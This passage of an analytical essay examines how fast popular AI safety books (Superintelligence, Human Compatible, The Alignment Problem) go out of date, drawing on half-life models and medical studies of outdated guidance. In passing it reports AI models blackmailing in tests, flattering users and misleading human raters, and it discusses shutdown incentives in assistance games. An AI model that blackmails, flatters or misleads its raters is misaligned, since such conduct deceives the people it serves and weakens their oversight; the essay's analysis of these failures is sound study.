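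| *AI Snake Oil* | From some time between January and May 2024 to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), preview of OpenAI's o1 (12 September) | 2 models, 0 methods |
| *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | From an unknown date to 31 December 2024 | Full version of o1 (5 December), deliberative alignment (20 December) | 1 model, 1 method |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | From mid-June 2025, if printing kept to plan, to 16 September 2025 | Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August) | 3 models, 0 methods |
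| *Obsolete* | From the end of April 2026, if the text was final then, to 15 September 2026 | Natural language autoencoders (7 May), *Teaching Claude Why* (8 May) | 2 methods |

When the GPT-3 paper appeared, Christian's book was already typeset and was either being printed or a few weeks from printing, so he could have added at most a few words about it. GPT-3 mattered to his subject because Ouyang and colleagues later trained it with human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Their paper came out in March 2022, so even if Christian had delayed printing to cover GPT-3, he would still have missed InstructGPT by about a year and a half.

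OpenAI released a preview of o1 in the month that *AI Snake Oil* went on sale, at least four months after Narayanan and Kapoor could last have made substantive changes to the book. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before it answers, according to the model's system card, a report on its safety (OpenAI, 2024). The 5 December version of the card mentioned deliberative alignment, but the full account of the method came out on 20 December. Hendrycks's hardback went on sale on 31 December. Because printing and distribution take months, no ordinary textbook published that day could have covered the method.

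The count of methods is strict, and a looser count would be higher. In September 2020, a month before *The Alignment Problem* came out, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to summarise text, and Ouyang and colleagues built directly on their work. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. This training rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe, whereas earlier training had often taught models to refuse outright. Both developments fell within a gap, but they were new uses or refinements of reinforcement learning with a reward model, and a general reader would probably not have noticed that they were missing.

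Six steps in the training sequence fall within the 50 months from March 2022 to May 2026, at intervals of 9, 5, 19, 13 and 4 months, or ten on average. At that rate, 0.6 new methods appear during a six-month publication gap and 1.2 during the full year from delivery to sale. These figures are rough, since the list is short and a different choice of steps would change them. They suggest that an author who describes the latest training method when delivering the manuscript should expect a newer one by the time the book is on sale. New models come out far more often, so a passage that names the most capable one will almost certainly be wrong on publication day.

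Methods are also older than the dates of their papers suggest. Anthropic had used the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, about six months before Kutasov and colleagues described them. Lovely was still working on *Obsolete* during those months, but he could not have written about techniques Anthropic had not yet published. The delay in publishing research therefore adds to the delay in publishing a book.

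### Problems, ideas and methods

The sequence supports the common claim that safety techniques turn over in months, if that means a notable new technique arrives every few months. It doesn't show that old techniques disappear that quickly. Learning from human preferences was nine years old in 2026, and Anthropic's researchers were still writing about the preference model they use for RLHF. How quickly the field changes depends on whether one follows a problem, an idea for solving it, or a particular method of applying that idea.

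The problem these techniques address changes most slowly. Ouyang and colleagues described it in 2022 as a mismatch between predicting the next word and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Kutasov and colleagues were still dealing with a version of it in 2026, when Claude treated a test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They write that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

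A 2020 explanation that a machine can learn what people want from their choices between examples would still describe what developers do, but a detailed account of who makes the choices and what the computer does with them would have needed several revisions. In 2017, people compared the movements of simulated robots. By the end of 2022, a model was making some of the comparisons, guided by a short list of principles. In 2023, DPO made the separate reward model optional. The written principles later grew from about ten to a document of 20,000 words.

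This also limits how much the long life of RLHF should reassure an author. Anthropic used it for Claude 4, but the kind of data that had been good enough for chatbots no longer was once the models began to act on their own. A book that described RLHF as the way to make chatbots behave could have been correct about the method and still have left its readers too optimistic, because the models were now doing a different job.

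Particular methods can be replaced very quickly. In 2026, Anthropic's team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads off the concepts that a model represents in the middle of its calculation. By October, less than ten months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which could serve as a "drop-in replacement". An author who included the J-lens in a manuscript that spring would have had trouble adding the J++ lens at the proof stage. The idea behind both, that one can translate a model's internal activity into words, needed no correction.

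Deliberative alignment has lasted longer, though the method has changed. OpenAI trained a model on its own reasoning, while several papers from 2025 used one model to teach another. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) was still building on the method sixteen months after OpenAI published it, using a strong reasoning model to teach a weaker one.

Ideas can also come back. Early interpretability researchers studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If that was right, researchers had to separate the concepts before they could interpret the network, which was the argument for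 using sparse autoencoders.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread this evidence. Much of it came from an image model, and he blames those results on faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He calls his view a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap's results support part of it for language models. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

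Their findings have not yet changed common practice, since Shone and Dunlap write that few of today's tools work with neurons. But the findings make it risky to call a passage obsolete just because researchers have moved on. A chapter from 2020 that explained how to read a network neuron by neuron would have looked out of date in 2024. By the end of 2026 it would have described active research again, though an author would have to explain why researchers had left it.

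### The age of references

The age of the works that researchers cite is a rough measure of how fast their field moves. In discussing earlier work on alignment and human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues cite 20 works from 2016 to 2022. The median date is 2019, three years before they published. Shone and Dunlap cite 12 works from 2020 to 2025 for the three objections to studying neurons. The median date is 2023, again three years before publication. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concerns a single technique, and the ten works it cites to introduce that technique date from 2023 to 2025. Half are from 2025, the year before it appeared, and the median age is about a year and a half.

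The difference fits the distinction between ideas and methods, but three passages are far too few to establish a rate for the field. The number of papers has also grown quickly, so there is more recent work to cite, which lowers the age of references even when older work holds up. And a citation does not mean that the people citing a work still accept or use it. Shone and Dunlap cite most of their 12 to argue that researchers drew the wrong conclusion from them.

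## How to judge whether a chapter is out of date

The only reliable way to tell whether a chapter is out of date is to check its individual statements, because a chapter can be right with old references or wrong with recent ones. Some statements go out of date much faster than others. A sentence naming the most capable model may be wrong within weeks, while a sentence saying that OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 will stay true. It therefore helps to sort the statements by how quickly they are likely to go out of date before judging them, rather than give one verdict on the whole chapter.

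### Six kinds of statement

Researchers in other fields sort facts by how long they last. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) distinguishes questions whose answers never change, change over several years, or change within a year. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes software that learns from patient data how long each kind of fact stays current. In its example of a melanoma patient, a blood-pressure reading becomes outdated after 4 days, a record of treatment after 98 days, and a genetic test result after 3,847 days, or more than ten years.

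Six kinds cover nearly everything in a book on AI safety. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems and test scores | "The best model answers 60% of these questions correctly." | A new model |
| Named techniques | "Developers use RLHF to make chatbots helpful." | Developers change the technique or stop using it |
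| Forecasts | "Machines will do most office work by 2030." | The date passes and the event has not happened |
| Laws and organisations | "No country requires AI companies to publish safety plans." | A new law, a merger, a closure |
| History | "Researchers first tried the method on Atari games." | New evidence about the past, which is rare |
| Conceptual arguments | "A machine with a goal has a reason to stop people switching it off." | Someone finds a flaw in the reasoning, or a premise stops being true |

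Many sentences combine different kinds of claim. For example, "RLHF, which trains today's best chatbots, cannot control a machine that is cleverer than its raters" contains a claim about current systems and a conceptual argument. The claim about current systems could go out of date next year without affecting the argument, so the two need to be judged separately.

### Four verdicts

A statement is still right if a reader could repeat it today without correction. It is incomplete if it is true but leaves out a later development the reader needs. The statement "In RLHF, people compare the model's answers" has been incomplete since December 2022, when Anthropic's researchers let a model make some of the comparisons.

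A statement is superseded if it was right when written but describes a method or system that is no longer the main one in use. For example, a 2024 sentence calling sparse autoencoders Google DeepMind's main interpretability project is now superseded. A statement is false if it was wrong when written, or if it made a general claim that later events refuted.

Whether a statement in a book is superseded or false often depends on its wording. If it names an old model and gives that model's score correctly, it may be superseded, but it is not false. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that tested language models. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Gabashvili points out that a successor does not make the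 findings invalid.

Many writers leave out the model's name. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in this kind of research state their conclusions about "AI" in general. It gives the hypothetical example of a study in which a cheap model, without tools or a reasoning mode, does badly at medical diagnosis, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. That conclusion becomes false once any language model succeeds, even if the result for the tested model remains true. The same applies to a sceptic's claim that AI cannot do something and to a worrier's claim that no method can make it safe.

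Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The newest model might fail the same test, so a result's age alone doesn't show that its conclusion is false. That takes evidence that a newer system succeeds.

A forecast gets no verdict and stays out of the count until its date arrives or the predicted event happens. A statement that was already wrong on the freeze date is false, but it belongs on a separate list because the passage of time did not make it wrong.

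### A formula for decay

If a set of statements loses the same proportion of its current members in every equal period, a short formula describes the loss:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the share of statements still current at content age t, and h is their half-life. In a strict count, only statements that are still right count as current, while a looser count also includes incomplete ones. The person counting should choose which to use before starting.

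Suppose that statements about current systems have a half-life of 12 months and conceptual arguments have a half-life of 120 months. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. When the content is 48 months old, four half-lives have passed for the statements about systems, so 2^(−4), or about 6%, are still current. Only 0.4 of a half-life has passed for the arguments, so 2^(−0.4), or about 76%, are still current.

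| Content age | Half-life of 12 months | Half-life of 120 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 97% |
| 12 months | 50% | 93% |
| 48 months | 6% | 76% |
| 120 months | 0.1% | 50% |

A chapter that contains both kinds of statement ages quickly at first and then slowly, so it has no single half-life. Most of the statements that go out of date early are about systems. With 20 statements of each kind, half of the 40 would be out of date after about 31 months, but it would take about another 89 months for half of the remaining 20 to go out of date.

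The formula doesn't show whether statements fail one at a time or in clusters. In AI they may well fail in clusters, when a single new system appears. Zhu (2026) compared the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve tests in *One Capability or Many?* and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. A model that beats its rivals on one test therefore usually beats them on the others. If a chapter quotes the record on eight tests, one release could make most of those records out of date on the same day. An average of 50% after a year might then mean that half of such chapters are still accurate and the other half are almost entirely out of date.

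The half-life may also be getting shorter. Trišović (2026) tracked researchers' use of 62 language models in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* and measured how long each one's use stayed above half its peak. This lifespan was 23% shorter for each later year of release. If statements about current systems followed the same trend, a half-life of 12 months for a 2023 book would correspond to about five and a half months for a 2026 one. A rate measured on old books would then overstate how long new ones stay current.

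### How medicine has measured the problem

Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials of a treatment. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) studied 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 for signs that they needed updating because of newer evidence. These signs included a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, the size of the effect changing by at least half, and new information about harm.

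Such a sign appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median review lasted 5.5 years without one. But 23% had a sign within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% by the day they came out. Only 11% had a sign within two years of the end of the literature search, which is the nearest thing a review has to a freeze date.

In 1992 Antman and colleagues compared textbook chapters and review articles on heart attacks with the trial results available when experts wrote them. They recalculated the combined result of the trials each time a new one appeared, to find the year when the evidence for a treatment became convincing, and checked when the experts began to recommend it. According to Rennie and Chalmers in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, more than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific cases, until 13 years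 after the trials could have shown that they worked. The delay was ten years for routine use of antiplatelet drugs, which make clots less likely to form.

A year at the printer accounts for little of a 13-year delay. Most of it must have arisen because the experts did not combine the trials or were not persuaded by them. Online textbooks have no printing delay but still fall behind, which supports this explanation. *How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?* (Jeffery, Navarro and colleagues, 2012) checked four of them on the same 200 topics. The best one omitted newer evidence that differed from its advice on 23% of topics, and the worst did so on 60%. The best had also updated its topics most recently, 170 days earlier on average, compared with 427 to 488 days for the other three.

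COVID-19 guidance changed at a pace closer to AI's. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the British body that issues medical guidelines. Half had lapsed after 739 days. Advice on drugs lasted a median of 335 days and advice on other treatments 775 days, so even within one disease, some kinds of advice lasted longer than others.

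At the other extreme, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues asked liver specialists to judge 474 conclusions from articles published between 1945 and 1999 for *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010). The specialists considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete but not false, and 21% false. The conclusions had a half-life of 45 years.

The next table applies the formula to the half-life from each of these studies to predict the share still current at another time. The row on whole guidelines relies on *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* for the results of a study by Shekelle and colleagues.

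| What the researchers followed | Half-life | Time elapsed | Predicted share current | Measured share current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 2 years | 78% | 77% |
| Whole guidelines | 5.8 years | 3.6 years | 65% | 90% |
| COVID-19 recommendations | 739 days | 781 days | 48% | 25% |
| Conclusions about liver disease | 45 years | 20 years | 73% | 85% |

The formula works well for the reviews and badly for two of the others. A quarter of the COVID-19 recommendations lapsed in the six weeks between day 739 and day 781, and a smooth curve misses that kind of cluster. New evidence may not explain the cluster, because McFarlane and colleagues also counted a recommendation as lapsed when NICE withdrew a whole guideline or merged it into another, so one administrative decision could end many recommendations at once.

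### What carries over to AI safety

The procedures transfer well to book chapters. Judges can define in advance what counts as out of date, and work separately before comparing their verdicts. Jeffery and colleagues had two people assess the first 20 topics, and their agreement beyond chance was 91%. Judges can also separate superseded claims from false ones, as six specialists did in the liver study. Obsolescence was harder to judge than truth, and the specialists split evenly on it in 26 cases, compared with nine for truth.

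Antman and colleagues could compare a textbook's advice with the number of patients who died in trials, but AI safety has fewer settled outcomes of this kind. Nobody can yet count how often a technique keeps a superintelligent machine under control, so researchers test existing models and argue about how far the results apply to superintelligent ones. The value of these tests is often uncertain. Zhu cites a review in which Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

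Strong evidence is scarce even where AI research and medicine overlap. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Only 2.5% of the records, and 0.71% of those on safety guardrails, used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old. Although a drug that dissolved clots in 1985 still works today, a trial of an old model may reveal little about its successor.

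Verdicts on history, laws and test scores can be about as firm as those in medicine. A verdict on whether a technique works needs to name the model and the test. A reader can assess a conceptual argument by checking whether its factual premises still hold and whether anyone has exposed a gap in its reasoning. If informed people still disagree about the conclusion, it would be unfair for a reader to call the argument false merely because they side with its opponents.

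### Where the verdicts can go wrong

Hindsight makes authors look more careless than they were. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) showed that two very large trials of a clot-dissolving drug, in 1986 and 1988, did not change what earlier trials had established. A textbook author waiting for those trials could not have known they would leave the conclusion unchanged. Similarly, someone judging an AI book knows which of a year's many papers turned out to matter, but its author could not have known this when writing. To decide whether the author made a mistake, the judge should use only what was public on the freeze date.

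Poynard and colleagues reduced bias by hiding each conclusion's date, journal and authors from the specialists. Anyone testing AI books this way can hide the title and author from the judges, which matters when some authors are worried about AI and others are sceptical of those worries. The date is harder to hide, because a sentence about GPT-3 reveals roughly when the text was written.

Counting outdated chapters can give a very different result from counting outdated statements. Suppose a chapter contains 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of still being right. If they fail independently, about a third of such chapters would contain at least one outdated statement, though only 2% of all the statements would be outdated. Medical guidelines show a similar contrast. García and Sanabria found that about 78% of 113 individual recommendations were still valid after four years, whereas Shekelle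 and colleagues found that 13 of 17 whole guidelines needed an update. The two studies covered different guidelines, so the unit explains only some of the difference. A chapter that lists 30 historical dates will also score better on a count by sentence than one that leaves them out, even if its author didn't intend this.

Counting the false sentences in a chapter doesn't reveal what it omits. A chapter on AI risk from early 2020 might contain no false statements and still not mention chatbots, which a reader in 2026 would need to know about. Jeffery and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the newer evidence and checking whether each textbook included it. One textbook's page on narrowed kidney arteries, updated in December 2009, did not cite a trial from the previous month that had found a common procedure harmful. For AI books, a reader can first list the main developments,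 perhaps from a broad survey such as the *International AI Safety Report*, and then look for each one in the chapter. A missing development counts against the author only if it came before the freeze date, but the reader will need to read about any later ones elsewhere.

Every verdict also needs a date, because it can change over time. In 2009, Poynard and colleagues updated the 474 verdicts they had made in 2000, and five changed. Two true conclusions had become false and a third had become obsolete, while one false conclusion and one obsolete conclusion had become true. The renewed interest in reading networks neuron by neuron is a similar reversal.

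The judge should also estimate when each statement went out of date. If someone first checks a 2014 book in 2026 and dates every failure to 2026, a sentence that went out of date in 2016 appears to have lasted twelve years instead of two. After a critic pointed out this problem, Poynard and colleagues estimated the year in which each conclusion became obsolete or false. For AI books this is often easy, because the model or method that made a sentence out of date usually has a known release date.

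## Which parts of the popular books aged fastest

In all five popular books, the passages that aged fastest describe what AI systems could do or how they worked. The arguments about very capable machines have mostly lasted, partly because nobody has yet built a machine that would settle them. Publishing delays do not explain every outdated passage, since Christian's account of language models was behind the research before he delivered it, and Yudkowsky and Soares have corrected three sentences that were wrong from the start.

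### Superintelligence

Bostrom's first chapter reviews the history of AI and what programs could do when he wrote it. In 2012 the best Go programs played the board game like very strong amateurs, and they had been improving by about one dan (grade) a year. Bostrom wrote that if this continued, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade".

The forecast of a decade from 2012 was five or six years too slow, depending on which match one counts. In early 2016 the forum post *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning* reported that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

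Terence Eden, who reviewed the book in April 2026, lists this forecast among those that were "spot on". Bostrom was right that machines would win, but wrong about the date. In his defense, the forecast depended on the old rate of progress continuing, and it did not. The programs he described chose moves by playing out many possible games. *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (Works in Progress, 2022) explains that DeepMind added deep neural networks, trained AlphaGo on thousands of human games, and then improved it through reinforcement learning. This better method arrived within two years of the book's publication. Critics often accuse people who worry about AI of expecting too much too soon, but Bostrom underestimated the pace of progress in this case.

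His claim about language is harder to judge. He wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably also have matched the rest of human intelligence, or be "but a very short step" from doing so. Eden doubted this, writing that computers could now interpret most ordinary language but that he saw no leap to general intelligence and no acceleration of art or science.

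The popular books' coverage of science was out of date within months. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem on 20 November. Alpöge also announced that day that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day.

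These results weaken Eden's objection more than they support Bostrom. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years before the Riemann proof. That is a short time in the history of AI, but Bostrom didn't say how long he meant. He was also writing about everything human intelligence can do, not just mathematics. In the same chapter he recalls that people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence, but a fairly simple program turned out to be enough. Language could be another such case. By the end of 2026 that looks less likely than it did in April, but the question is still open.

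The second chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers five routes to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people. In the paperback, AI gets about eight pages and biological enhancement about eleven, which looks odd in 2026. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptic's review, points out that the book could not cover the design behind ChatGPT, because researchers first published it in 2017.

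Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Experts already disagreed about its promise when Bostrom was writing. He and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose brain emulation, compared with none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI researchers.

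Researchers have since made real progress, but on very small brains. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), so a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map is also not a working copy of a brain. After the map's release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The program that played Beat Saber had been trained on one piece of music and failed on others.

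Bostrom's chapter on genetic enhancement reads less like science fiction than it did in 2014. He calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos might add about 12 IQ points, if parents could identify the best one. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reported in December that the company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of embryos' intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. It adds that several organisations question the accuracy of such estimates. The two figures may not measure the same thing. If 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten, the gain over an average embryo would be about half that.

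Bostrom also considered repeatedly selecting embryos over many generations in a laboratory, which could in theory produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Neither this nor brain emulation had a deadline. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes both as likely to succeed after enough gradual progress, and nothing so far has shown otherwise. But a child selected as an embryo in 2026 will not be an adult until the mid-2040s. Language models have already made AI the leading route, so a reader who gives all five routes equal attention will get a poor idea of where the research is.

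The twelfth chapter is about how to give a machine good values. *Superintelligence 20*, another post from the reading group, lists the chapter's first five options. Programmers could write the values by hand, breed programs by artificial selection, reward good behaviour, let the machine acquire values from experience as children do, or start it with temporary values and replace them later. The chapter then discusses having the machine learn people's values. Bostrom thought writing values by hand was close to hopeless, because every moral term would have to be defined in the programming language and, ultimately, in terms of the contents of memory registers.

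Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom the post quotes, argued that, contrary to Bostrom, understanding ethics was one of AI's easier problems, because a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morality. He also found it "hard to see" what would stop programmers from making the machine follow that morality once it understood it. He suggested naming a group of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of.

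Davis was right that an AI could learn what people mean by ethical terms. Since December 2022, Anthropic has trained models on principles written in ordinary English, and nobody has had to define "harm" in terms of memory registers. But he was too confident that an AI with this understanding would obey. Claude 4 had learned a great deal about human ethics and still sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Bostrom had already pointed out elsewhere in the book that a machine might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it.

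In the discussion below *Superintelligence 20*, one commenter divided the task into working out what people want, writing it down precisely, and making a machine act on it. Language models have made writing it down much easier than Bostrom expected, because a developer can now state a value in a sentence that the model can interpret. But nobody can yet check that the model will interpret it correctly in every new situation, and Bostrom's defenders can reasonably argue that this was always his worry. The chapter is still right that hand-coding values is a bad plan, but its list of alternatives is incomplete.

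Some of the book's shorter forecasts have held up. Bostrom expected demand for running digital minds to push up the price of computing hardware, which Eden thinks has happened. Bostrom also warned that an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, could influence people through subtly manipulative messages. Eden sees an early form of this in chatbots that flatter their users, though he does not think the machines intend it. Bostrom's categories have aged better than the book's descriptions of the programs that existed in 2014. Even Quillette's reviewer, who rejects most of the argument for doom, uses them, classing ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's customised versions of it, which can take actions, as "genies".

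### Human Compatible

In his third chapter, Russell lists breakthroughs that researchers would need before machines could match people, including language and common sense, learning that builds on earlier learning, and the ability to decide what to think about. The item on language aged fastest. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could hold a long conversation about almost any subject, so a general statement that machines lacked language would have been out of date about three years after the book's publication. It is harder to judge whether the other breakthroughs have happened, because researchers disagree about what would count as success.

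Russell devotes the later chapters to his proposal that machines should stay uncertain about what people want. Researchers have turned it into a mathematical problem called an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a paper Russell co-wrote, define it roughly as follows:

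1. The person has a goal, θ, that the machine cannot see. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal.
2. Both players act. The machine watches the person's action and changes its probabilities, since some goals make that action more likely than others.
3. Each round produces a reward, R, that depends on the situation, both actions and the hidden goal. Both players receive the same reward.
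4. The players try to make the expected total as large as possible:

expected total = E[ R₁(θ) + γR₂(θ) + γ²R₃(θ) + … ]

The number γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The machine scores well only if it helps with the person's real goal, but under RLHF a machine can score well by misleading the person who rates its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF gives a model little reason to ask what a user means, because the model is trained to get a high rating for a single answer.

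The same reasoning explains why an uncertain machine might let someone switch it off. Suppose a machine thinks a planned action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If it waits, and the owner stops it whenever the action would be harmful, the average is 6:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

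*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states the general point that the owner's decision to switch the machine off is evidence about what the owner wants, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working. A machine that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing from waiting. The argument also depends on the owner pressing the switch for good reasons. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian gave the example of a driver who knocks the autopilot's off button with an elbow while reaching for a drink. A car that obeyed immediately could cause a crash.

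Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that even a robot that learns from behaviour can be impossible to correct. A person and a robot build one of two shapes, A or B, out of blocks. At one stage, a block at the side is the only good next move for A, while a block at the side or on top is equally good for B. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes the person acts as if working alone. If it starts with a probability b for A and sees the person place a block at the side, its new probability for A can rise no higher than

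2b / (1 + b)

If b is 30%, the result is about 46%, so the robot still rates B as more likely and finishes B. A block on top would also lead it to build B, so a person who wants A cannot stop it. This happens whenever b is below one third.

A robot that expects hints from the person does better. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that move fits only B, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can calculate the best strategy exactly in games like this one, where a single action is enough to reveal the goal. Researchers still largely consider assistance games in general too complex to solve, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn later.

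That difficulty helps explain why companies didn't use the proposal for language models. They needed a method that worked on very large models, and RLHF did. Laidlaw and colleagues describe assistance games as poorly studied, with most earlier experiments using about ten possible goals or fewer. They tried a version of *Minecraft* in which an assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person is following. In simulations, a model of a human player working alone completed 71% of the house and took 200 actions to place or break blocks. With the new assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the simulated player took only 158 actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method gave almost no help.

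The assistant also worked with real people, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, saw the player remove one block, and removed the others. These results are good evidence that an assistance game can work with a very large number of goals, but a *Minecraft* house has a definite plan, and each block is either right or wrong. People asking a chatbot for advice often have no such plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply the method to language models, to replace RLHF. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, but the work is still theoretical.

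*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The machine is uncertain which utility function (a score for every possible outcome) describes the person's wishes, but it is designed to assume that one does. If people's values don't fit into such a function, the machine is looking for something that does not exist. Russell's defenders have a partial answer, because the hidden goal in an assistance game can be any information that describes the shared task, such as a set of tests a program has to pass. Russell also spends a whole chapter on how real people are inconsistent, change their minds and disagree. Neither reply proves that a formula can capture human values, so the dispute is unresolved.

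A reader in 2026 who knew only *Human Compatible* would badly misjudge how companies train AI. Developers used a different approach from Russell's and found that it worked well enough to sell. The success of chatbots does not refute his argument, and the flattery and blackmail that followed are the kinds of problem he wanted to avoid.

### The Alignment Problem

Five months after his book came out, Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he had focused on "a previous generation of language models", which used word embeddings instead of transformers. He said he would write more about transformers if he were starting again.

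A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns these lists by predicting which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to the list for "queen". The same arithmetic can turn "doctor" into "nurse", which is how researchers found that the programs had learned stereotypes from their text.

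Each word has only one list, however, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017, starts with similar lists but revises them according to context. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give the words around it and adds a mixture of their information:

revised list for "bank" = original list + w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …

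Here v₁ and v₂ are lists of numbers calculated from the surrounding words, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. In "the bank of the river", a large weight on "river" moves "bank" towards the meaning "riverside". The transformer repeats this through many layers, then uses the result to predict the next word. GPT-3 and ChatGPT work this way.

Norton's production schedule doesn't explain the omission, because the transformer paper came out more than two years before Christian delivered his manuscript, and he could have added a section at any time until then. The slow part was the writing, which took about three years after he started full-time work on the book in 2016, before the paper appeared. Embeddings were arguably the right choice for a chapter about bias, because the arithmetic lets a beginner see the stereotype directly. Transformers also still begin by turning pieces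 of words into lists of numbers, so what the reader learns is useful, if incomplete.

The bias did not disappear with the older models. Works in Progress noted in 2022 that GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism. Christian's chapter on fairness covers software that helps judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be equally well calibrated for both and also make the same kinds of mistake equally often in each. This central result is mathematical, so no later model can change it. The court cases and companies in the chapter are now history, but Christian's account of them can stay correct.

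Christian's chapter on transparency has aged more. Many of the tools it covers were for models that classify images or predict medical outcomes. In 2021 he said researchers had no comparable tools for transformers and guessed that transparency was about five years behind. From 2023, work on sparse autoencoders supplied some of these tools, which left the chapter incomplete about three years after publication.

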